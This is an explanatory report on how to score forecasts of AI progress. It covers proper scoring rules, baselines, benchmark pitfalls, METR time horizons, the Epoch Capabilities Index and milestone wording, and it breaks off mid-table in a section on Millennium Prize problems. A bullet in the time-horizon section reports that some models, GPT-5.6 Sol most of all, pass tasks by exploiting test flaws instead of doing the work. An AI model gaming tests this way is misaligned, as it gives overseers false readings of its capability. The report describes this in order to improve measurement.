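# Choosing outcome measures for scoring forecasts of AI capability and progress

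## What scoring a forecast requires

Forecast scoring means comparing a prediction with what later happened and giving the result a number. Its best-known formula comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier published it in 1950. Psychologists later used it to grade predictions about politics and war, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). People can usually agree on whether it rained, but there is no agreed measure of AI progress. Anyone who wants to score a forecast about AI progress must therefore first choose an outcome to score it against, and that choice can determine whether a forecaster appears too cautious or too bold.

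### From a belief to a question with an answer

The belief that AI will soon do most office work is too vague to score. "Soon" has no date, "most" has no threshold, and "do" could cover anything from drafting emails under supervision to running an accounts department alone.

Public forecasts often have the same gaps. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. As reported, the warning has a deadline, but a handful of lost jobs would satisfy "some", and "could" is compatible with any outcome. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on context, and that a forecaster who seems to have been wrong can always say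 the event almost happened or will happen eventually. "A real possibility" sounds firmer, but *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (Tetlock, 2016) gives it a range of 0.22 to 0.89.

A forecast that someone can score has six parts. Here they are for an invented forecast about office work.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity of interest: what we want the forecast to inform us about | How soon AI could do most office work |
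| Target: the measurable outcome that stands in for it | Employment of payroll and bookkeeping clerks |
| Resolution criterion: the written rule that settles the question | "Yes" if the national statistics office's first published figure for 2028 is at least 20% below its figure for 2025 |
| Date | Forecast made on 1 January 2027; outcome known in 2029 |
| Stated probability or range | 30% |
| Scoring rule | Brier score |

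Most of this report concerns the step from the first row to the second. Clerical employment is only one measure that could be used to test the belief. Others include scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems), AI companies' revenue from business customers, a milestone such as an AI system closing a firm's monthly accounts without correction, and the judgment of a panel of experts.

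Task automation and job loss need not move together. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, expected AI to automate mundane tasks over the next 18 months without taking over white-collar jobs. If he is right, a forecaster who expected fast automation could score well on a measure of tasks automated and badly on a measure of jobs lost. Tetlock's 2016 slides contain a similar case. They sketched five targets for an industrial revolution driven by AI, including the match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, and the automation of half of all accounting jobs by 2020. AlphaGo won, but accountants kept most of their jobs, so a forecaster who gave both outcomes a high probability would have scored well on the first and badly on the second.

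### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Write p for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the two most common rules as follows, with lower scores better on both:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −log(the probability given to what actually happened)

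Suppose the forecaster puts 30% on the fall in clerical employment. If it happens, the Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it does not, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. With natural logarithms, the logarithmic scores are 1.20 and 0.36. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always gets a Brier score of 0.25. Published Brier scores can be compared only if they use the same scale. Some papers, including *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), use a doubled version that runs from 0 to 2 and gives the 50% forecaster 0.5.

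Why square the error, when the plain distance between p and y looks simpler? Because plain distance pays people to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes 30% and states p expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 0. The best move is to say "impossible" while believing nothing of the kind. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes q and states p expects

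q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The stated forecast p does not affect q(1 − q), and the other term, (p − q)², is zero only when p equals q, so honesty gives the best expected score. A forecaster who believes 30% and states 30% has an expected score of 0.21. Stating 10% instead raises it to 0.25, which is worse. Statisticians call a rule proper if no other answer beats the honest one in expectation, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. Both scores above are strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that marking forecasts right or wrong is proper but not strictly proper, because the mark depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls, so 51% and 99% earn the same mark.

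The two strictly proper rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, treat unlikely events differently. If two of 100 improbable AI milestones occur, a forecaster who gave every milestone 0% gets an average Brier score of 0.0200, and one who gave every milestone 5% gets 0.0205. Lower is better, so the first forecaster narrowly wins despite having ruled out two events that happened. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster's average is infinite and the second's is 0.11. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that always forecasting 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true rate.

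Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, favour logarithmic rules for rare catastrophes because a forecaster can recover from a wrong 0% under the Brier score but never under a logarithmic rule. An infinite penalty is awkward to average, and the obvious fix is to cap it. However, *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, explains that a capped rule is no longer proper. If every probability below 0.001 counts as 0.001, a person who believes 0.0005 does better by saying zero.

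More than one scoring rule is proper. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and all real forecasters are imperfect. Whoever runs the scoring therefore has to decide which mistakes matter most.

A larger limit is that a proper rule rewards honest forecasts whether or not the question is a good one to ask. The algebra above contains p, q and y, where y is the target as written, and no term for the quantity of interest. A forecaster who gives an honest 30% on the payroll clerks earns the best expected score available, whether or not payroll clerk jobs have much to do with AI. Employers might cut those jobs in a recession or move the work abroad.

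Forecasters can confuse the question being scored with a larger one. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls a tournament question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat. Some participants with strong views instead answered whether Israel had killed him, and said no. The investigators did find evidence of polonium, which could have got there in several ways. Those participants had substituted their opinion about Israel's guilt for a probability that polonium would be found, which made their forecasts less accurate.

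### Ranges and their coverage

Many AI outcomes are numbers, such as a benchmark score or a year's revenue, and forecasters often give a range for them. A forecaster who gives an 80% range thinks there is an 80% chance that the true value will fall within it. Interval coverage is the share of such ranges that contained the true value, and for 80% ranges it should be about 80%. Much lower coverage means the ranges were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident.

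Measuring coverage reliably takes a fair number of questions. Even perfectly calibrated 80% ranges will, by chance, contain six or fewer of ten independent outcomes about one time in eight. Outcomes in AI are also rarely independent. One unexpectedly strong model can push six benchmark scores above their ranges, and those misses are closer to one mistake than to six.

A forecaster can also get good coverage without knowing anything. If eight of ten ranges run from zero to a trillion and the other two are absurdly thin, coverage will be a perfect 80%. Tetlock's 2015 class dealt with the same weakness in probabilities. A forecaster who says only 60% or 40% can be perfectly calibrated, in that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, while offering only what Tetlock called "minor shades of 'maybe'". The remedy is to report the width of the ranges alongside their coverage, or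 to ask for a full probability distribution and score it with a rule designed for distributions. Waghmare and Ziegel describe one such rule, the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results.

### Scores need a baseline

Whether a Brier score of 0.20 is good depends on how hard the questions were. In one year of the tournament that Tetlock's team won, the status quo held on about 70% of questions. A person who knew only that figure, and gave change a 30% chance every time, would have scored 0.49 on the questions where change occurred and 0.09 on the rest. That averages 0.21, so a score of 0.20 on those questions would show almost no insight beyond the base rate.

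The two main baselines for numerical targets are "no change", which repeats the latest value, and "the trend continues", which extends the recent line. Which is harder to beat depends on the target. If scores on a benchmark have been rising by 15 points a year, a forecaster deserves little credit for beating "no change". For clerical employment, which moves slowly, "no change" may be the stronger baseline. Both can be difficult to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters in a 2022 tournament on global risks failed to beat either one, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving variables or improbable events that did not occur. Tetlock (2015) said in a later session of *Edge Master Class 2015* that, on five-year questions in earlier studies, people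 who beat chance still did no better than simple extrapolation.

Other forecasters can also serve as the baseline. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a standardised score, which takes a person's Brier score on a question, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. This removes the advantage of picking easy questions. It also removes any error the whole group shared, so the score is much better for finding talented individuals than for judging whether forecasters in general saw AI progress coming.

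### Four qualities of a good target

A forecast's target should track the quantity of interest, so that evidence about the target also informs us about that quantity. It should be reliably measurable, have a resolution criterion that leaves no room for dispute, and resolve soon enough for the answer to be useful.

Measuring an outcome accurately is easy to confuse with settling a forecast about it. Employment statistics come from surveys with sampling error, and statistical offices revise them. A criterion that names the first published figure prevents disputes over the answer but doesn't make the figure more accurate. By contrast, researchers testing an AI system in a bookkeeper's role might record every error accurately and still disagree about whether the system "can do the job".

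The four qualities trade off against each other. To stay as close as possible to the office-work belief, we could choose the target "AI can do most of the tasks that office workers now do, equally well and more cheaply". Somebody must then list the tasks, weight them, test systems on them and judge the quality of the results, and people can dispute each of those steps. The answer may also arrive too late to be useful. If we instead choose "a model scores 90% on a named spreadsheet test by December 2027", anyone can settle the forecast in minutes, but we may learn very little about office work from the result.

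Tetlock calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Rigorous questions leave no room for debate about which side was right, but they tend to be about small matters. He contrasts Spanish bond yields, which anyone can look up, with the survival of the eurozone, which policymakers worry about. In his description, critics see tournaments as being like the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

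An American intelligence research agency funded the tournaments that made Tetlock's name, and it wanted quick feedback on analysts' judgement. The organisers deliberately chose questions that would resolve soon and that experts put between 10% and 90% likely, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They wrote the paper in reply to Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme risks, who had charged that such contests miss the rare events that matter most. They argue, fairly, that different goals call for different methods, but concede that it is unclear how far the training that improves short-run forecasts would improve judgements of rare, high-impact events. Until somebody shows a link, a good record on short-run questions is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting such events.

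Karger and colleagues propose using a portfolio of short-run questions to forecast long-run outcomes. One of their examples, close to that of the office worker, is rapid AI progress causing major dislocation in white-collar labour markets by 2040. They would track several short-run indicators, each closely correlated with the long-run outcome but only loosely with the others. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected to Tetlock in the 2015 class that small events may not add up to the big one. He agreed that they need not, and said they would only shift the probabilities. The usefulness of the indicators depends on the size of that shift, and Karger and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how fast the predictive links fade with time.

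*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) observes that forecasting research had put comparatively little work into choosing targets, and tries to quantify how relevant a question is. It starts from an "ultimate question", in this case whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It then rates each shorter-run question by its value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to shift their view of the ultimate question. A question about a dramatic event that will almost certainly not happen rates low, because the forecaster expects to learn little from the event's absence.

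Eight forecasters, nearly all of them superforecasters (people with top records in earlier tournaments), rated questions the researchers had built from expert interviews, along with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, they rated the purpose-built ones nine times as informative on average, which suggests that popularity is a poor guide to relevance. But the ratings were snap judgements by very few people, and they record what those people expected to change their minds, which may differ from what predicts the outcome.

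Even the best questions would leave most of a forecaster's uncertainty about the ultimate question unresolved. The top-rated one, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050, would resolve an expected 6.3% of it, compared with 3.6% for the best question with a 2030 deadline and 0.3% for the best from the platforms.

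## Benchmark scores and task time horizons as targets

Forecasters like benchmark scores as targets because they are numerical, come out with almost every major model, and can usually be checked in a public table. Forecasters can also extrapolate the trend in past scores, and graders can use that trend as a baseline to compare forecasters against.

In a survey by AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, 421 people forecast how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and one question was "What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?" *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey's five benchmarks and what would count as a score on each.

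| Benchmark | Tasks | Score that counted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code | Share solved, with one attempt at each |
| FrontierMath | Several hundred very hard mathematics problems | Share answered correctly |
| OSWorld | 369 everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet | Share completed |
| Cybench | 40 problems from hacking competitions | Share solved, using the tasks as first published in August 2024 |
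| RE-Bench | 7 open-ended problems in machine-learning research | Average score, where 0 is the starting code and 1 is an expert's solution; repeated attempts allowed if they cost less than human experts |

The rule about attempts mattered while the survey was still open, when OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and reported a score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith and colleagues did not count the score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts. Choosing the best attempt this way depends on hidden tests that show which fix is right, and a software engineer at work doesn't have them.

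### What can change a score besides better AI

The result can depend on who runs the test. The survey gave o3's starting score on FrontierMath as 24%, an estimate based on OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, reports in its analysis of the survey that its own best score for o3 was about 18.7%. The year-end result of 40.7% also came from Epoch. The best score rose by 16.7 percentage points in 2025 if OpenAI's figure is the starting point, and by 22 points, about a third more, if Epoch's is.

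OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch holds back. A forecasting question scored only on those 50 would remove the worry that a model had seen the answers, but each problem would be worth two percentage points, so luck would affect the score more.

Tasks can change after people have made their forecasts. The maintainers of OSWorld update it continuously. A major revision in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and the maintainers later edited a further tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks use live web pages, which can change without anyone editing the benchmark. Epoch also corrected its year-end score from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The survey quoted a human score of 72.4%, so a question on whether AI would match it would have resolved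 "no" on the first figure and "yes" on the second, although the human score came from an older set of tasks.

The RE-Bench question covered all seven original tasks, but the score used to resolve it, Gemini 3 Pro's 1.13, covered only five. Epoch thinks two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, might have scored higher if tested. Dropping two tasks also changes the highest possible score. Epoch's estimated maximum scores average 1.82 across the seven tasks, but the average for five could range from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are dropped. Some forecasters predicted scores above 1.82, probably because they had not checked the maximum.

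Faulty items also lower the highest score a model can reach. If 8% of a benchmark's problems have tests that reject correct solutions, a perfect model will score about 92%. Epoch cites analyses that put the share of faulty items in SWE-bench Verified between 5% and 10%. In Epoch's own runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. The survey's median forecast was 88%, so for it to be right, a single model had to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined. The best score was 80.9%. Epoch doubts that faulty items explain the shortfall, since a ceiling of 90% to 95% would still have allowed a score of 88%. The answer to a question about reaching 95%, however, would depend largely on how many items are faulty.

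A question about the "best score" is in practice about the best published score, and AI companies choose much of what they publish. Some forecasters underestimated the Cybench result partly because they expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that is good at hacking might attract unwelcome scrutiny. Public tables can also be out of date. The survey's organisers told people that the best Cybench score was 35%, because they did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. By contrast, Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first in announcements of new models, and companies work specifically on raising their scores on it.

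A resolution criterion can deal with much of this by specifying the benchmark version, the tester, the number of attempts and the permitted cost. But each condition makes it less likely that an eligible score will exist when the question closes. If the RE-Bench question had required all seven tasks, Gemini's score would not have counted. The criterion therefore also needs to state how the question resolves if nobody runs the required test.

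### Near misses and thresholds

Many forecasting questions ask only whether a score will pass a threshold. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40%, very close to the result of 40.7%. But someone who relied on that forecast to bet that the score would reach the threshold would have won if the threshold was 40% and lost if it was 41%.

Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance that a model would reach a benchmark threshold. If the threshold was 40% and the model reached it, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is excellent. If the threshold was 41% and the model missed it, the Brier score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have got by answering 50%. The thresholds differ by one percentage point, or three problems on a benchmark of 300, and running the same model again could change its score by that much.

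A threshold is reasonable when it means something in itself, such as the score of a human expert. If it is just a round number, graders learn more by asking about several thresholds or for a full probability distribution. They can then use the continuous ranked probability score. For a single-number forecast, this score equals the distance between the forecast and the result, so a forecast of 40% that missed by 0.7 percentage points would score 0.7, wherever the nearest round number was.

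### Percentage points and log-odds

The distance between a forecast and the outcome still depends on the scale. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecaster expected a score of 88%, a gain of 16.3 percentage points over o3's reported 71.7%. The actual result was 80.9%, a gain of 9.2 points, or 56% of the expected gain.

Percentage points are a poor measure of progress near the ends of a benchmark's scale. Moving from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's failures, while moving from 90% to 95% removes half of them. As a model improves, it first solves the problems that were slightly too hard for it. Near 100%, few such problems remain, so a large improvement may add only a point or two. Near 0%, a model can also improve a great deal before it solves anything, because nearly all the problems are still far too hard for it.

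A common correction is to use log-odds. For a score p, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Each increase of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, which takes the score to 73%, then 88%, 95% and 98%. These equal steps add 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points.

The three SWE-bench scores, 71.7%, 80.9% and 88%, have log-odds of 0.93, 1.44 and 1.99, so the actual gain was 0.51 and the expected gain was 1.06. On this scale, AI made 48% of the expected progress, compared with 56% in percentage points.

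The choice of starting score matters more. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept the 71.7%. Survey respondents who answered early saw a starting score of 55%. The best single-attempt score had reached 62% by the end of December 2024.

| Starting score | Share of expected gain, in percentage points | Share of expected gain, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 71.7% (o3, as OpenAI reported it) | 56% | 48% |
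| 62% (best accepted score in December 2024) | 73% | 63% |
| 55% (first shown to respondents) | 78% | 69% |

For the same forecast and result, measured progress can range from about half to more than three quarters of what people expected, depending on the starting score and the scale. Graders who report this ratio should choose both before the result is known.

Log-odds also have problems, because they are infinite at 0% and 100% and are only appropriate if a perfect score is possible. If 10% of the SWE-bench problems are impossible to solve, the formula should use 0.9 − p in place of 1 − p. The share of the expected gain that was achieved then falls from 48% to 34%, because the forecast of 88% is close to the maximum possible score of 90%.

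Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike a thermometer, on which one degree always means the same amount of warming. If he is right, scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. They would be enough to settle a question about a particular score, but not to support a claim that AI in general progressed at half the expected speed.

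### How METR's time horizon works

Benchmarks saturate when scores approach the maximum and no longer separate better systems from worse ones. This makes long-range forecasting questions hard to write. A benchmark that suits today's models will probably be too easy for those of 2030, and nobody has yet built one that will suit the 2030 models.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, so that easy and hard tasks share one scale. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

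METR uses tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. It pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts at most of them, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable human time, it generally uses an expert's estimate. The AI system then tries each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

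The next step is to fit a curve that links the length of a task to the chance of success. METR (2026) gives a formula that we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is

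h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The formula then gives a 75% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is about 1 hour and 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, so a forecast of "the time horizon" is ambiguous unless it specifies the success rate.

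METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. If the horizon grows by the same factor each year, the points lie on a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, D, and a forecaster who expects the trend to continue can predict

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(elapsed time / D).

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that task time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019. On that trend, if a model had a five-hour horizon at the start of a year, a successor would reach about 18 hours by the end of it.

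Unlike ordinary benchmarks, time horizons let METR add longer tasks without starting a new scale, and their unit has a meaning outside the test. Forecasters can therefore answer questions about years for which no suitable tasks exist yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one such question, on when an AI model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028.

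A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. It does not mean that a system can do 12 hours of an employee's work. METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike much paid work.

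A horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR reports that horizons in other fields, including mathematics and computer use, have grown at similar rates but differ greatly in length. Even within coding, the choice of tasks matters. In April 2026, Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon on METR's main tests, at 12 hours, but early results from a separate benchmark, MirrorCode, showed AI agents completing some coding tasks that would take a person weeks.

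### How precise the horizon is

A doubling of the time horizon is easier to interpret than a five-point gain on a benchmark, but it does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted unseen results better than METR's did on several proper scoring rules.

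The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks it lists as longest, which raises the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that this correction is uncertain.

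The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 failed some very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The unexpected failures had flattened the curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. The collection contained no task over 30 hours, so there was little data at the far end to correct this.

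METR tried other reasonable curves, which changed the model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about two. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

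The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more robust than their level. In a LessWrong reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, since inflating every horizon by the same proportion does not affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would affect it, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

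The doubling time may therefore be a better target than the horizon on a given date. A forecasting question about it must specify which years to include, since the pace appears to have changed over time.

### Settling a time-horizon question

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, encountered the problem of precision when checking her own forecast. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The top model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Less than two months later, after METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

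METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains Cotra's whole range of 15 to 40 hours. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or almost two years of progress at the long-run pace. A question that resolves on METR's central estimate still has a definite answer, but measurement error could easily determine whether a forecaster seems cautious or bold.

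The interval is wide because the task collection is close to saturated. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. If a model passed every task, any sufficiently large value of h would fit the data. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger collection as "nearly saturated". Since May, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

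One response is to ask about the 80% horizon, which is shorter and falls in a range where METR has more tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 that asked how long the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The 80% horizon avoids the very longest tasks, but it is more sensitive to the choice of curve. An alternative curve that METR considers reasonable could have put the new figure well above all three medians.

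METR's own decisions can also change the answer:

- **Corrections.** On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A question that closed in February could have resolved differently from one that closed a week later.
- **Missing models.** METR does not test every release, and a test usually takes at least one to two weeks. In August 2026 its website listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no horizon. The longest published horizon may therefore not belong to the best model.
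- **Cheating.** Some models pass tasks by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the work. METR (2026) found more of this in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and reports that the model's horizon depends heavily on how the testers treat such attempts.
- **New versions.** When METR enlarged its collection in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the old one. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, but they were not identical.

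*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update METR published on 20 November 2026, presents evidence from tests of public models and concludes that their capabilities are also getting harder to measure. It includes tasks much longer than those in the earlier collection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold at the 196-day doubling time.

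The longer tasks make the time horizon usable again for the models of late 2026, at least for work whose answers a computer can check. The update also covers more open-ended work, where models did less well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A single horizon does not show this difference, so a question written now should name the task collection as well as the success rate.

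### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It launched the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025, after working with Google DeepMind researchers on a way to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model (Epoch AI, 2026).

Comparing scores across benchmarks relies on models that have been tested on more than one. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, a sixteenfold difference. Model B has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. If both benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, we would expect B to have odds of 16 to 1 on the easy benchmark, or a score of 94%. A statistical model can combine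 many such comparisons to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty.

As old benchmarks saturate, Epoch can rely on harder ones if enough models have been tested on both. A forecaster can therefore ask about the index several years ahead without guessing which benchmarks will still be useful. A single faulty or heavily targeted benchmark also has less influence on the index than it would have if used alone. The index addresses the problem of a low ceiling with less work than METR does, because it needs no human timings and can use scores others have published.

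Combining benchmark scores into an index will not remove the bias that arises if AI companies focus on the same kinds of test or publish only their better results. Because the scale links all the benchmarks, new results can also change the estimates for older models, so a forecasting question should fix the date for reading the index. A five-point gain on the index does not correspond to anything a person could observe, whereas a time horizon at least refers to hours of human work.

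Lewis's objection about unequal steps applies here too. Epoch used the index to identify a possible acceleration in AI progress around April 2024. To call that an acceleration in capability, rather than just in index points, we have to assume that each point represents the same amount of improvement. That assumption is more plausible for the index than for a single benchmark near its ceiling, but using the index does not prove it.

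The index still ranks the models of late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top in November. That month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, so a place at the top of the index does not show that a model has reached any particular level of competence.

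Some analysts convert index scores into time horizons to fill the gaps in METR's measurements, which adds the conversion's uncertainty to that of both measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such conversions with figures from inside two AI companies. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks differ from METR's, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a forecast of METR's time horizon should be settled with METR's own measurements and not with a figure converted from the index.

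## Milestones and definitions of AGI as targets

A milestone target is an event that either has or has not happened by a given date, such as an AI system earning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It avoids the problem of unequal steps on a scale, and forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome can be scored directly with the Brier score. Writing a milestone down in advance also makes it harder to change later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have treated AI solving a famous mathematics problem as a reason to panic. He complains that people now dismiss each such feat and name another that would change their minds.

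Whether a forecast is scored as correct still depends on how the milestone is worded. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes surveys that asked AI researchers when AI would "play well enough to win the World Series of Poker". In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional players, including a former champion of that tournament, and three judges agreed that this met the milestone. If the surveys had asked when an AI would win the tournament, a program would have had to enter it. Researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted that AI would reach the milestone in 2027, eight years after the date the judges accepted.

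### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 it had recognised a solution to one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, and several groups had forecast when AI would solve another.

One group was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by 2040. AI researchers expected a longer wait, with a median date of about 2054 in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, cited in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table gives the wording from the 2023 edition of that survey, as VentureBeat reported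 it.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has hosted two stricter questions. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) requires an AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is about who will solve the next problem, not when.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Forecast |
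|---|---|---|
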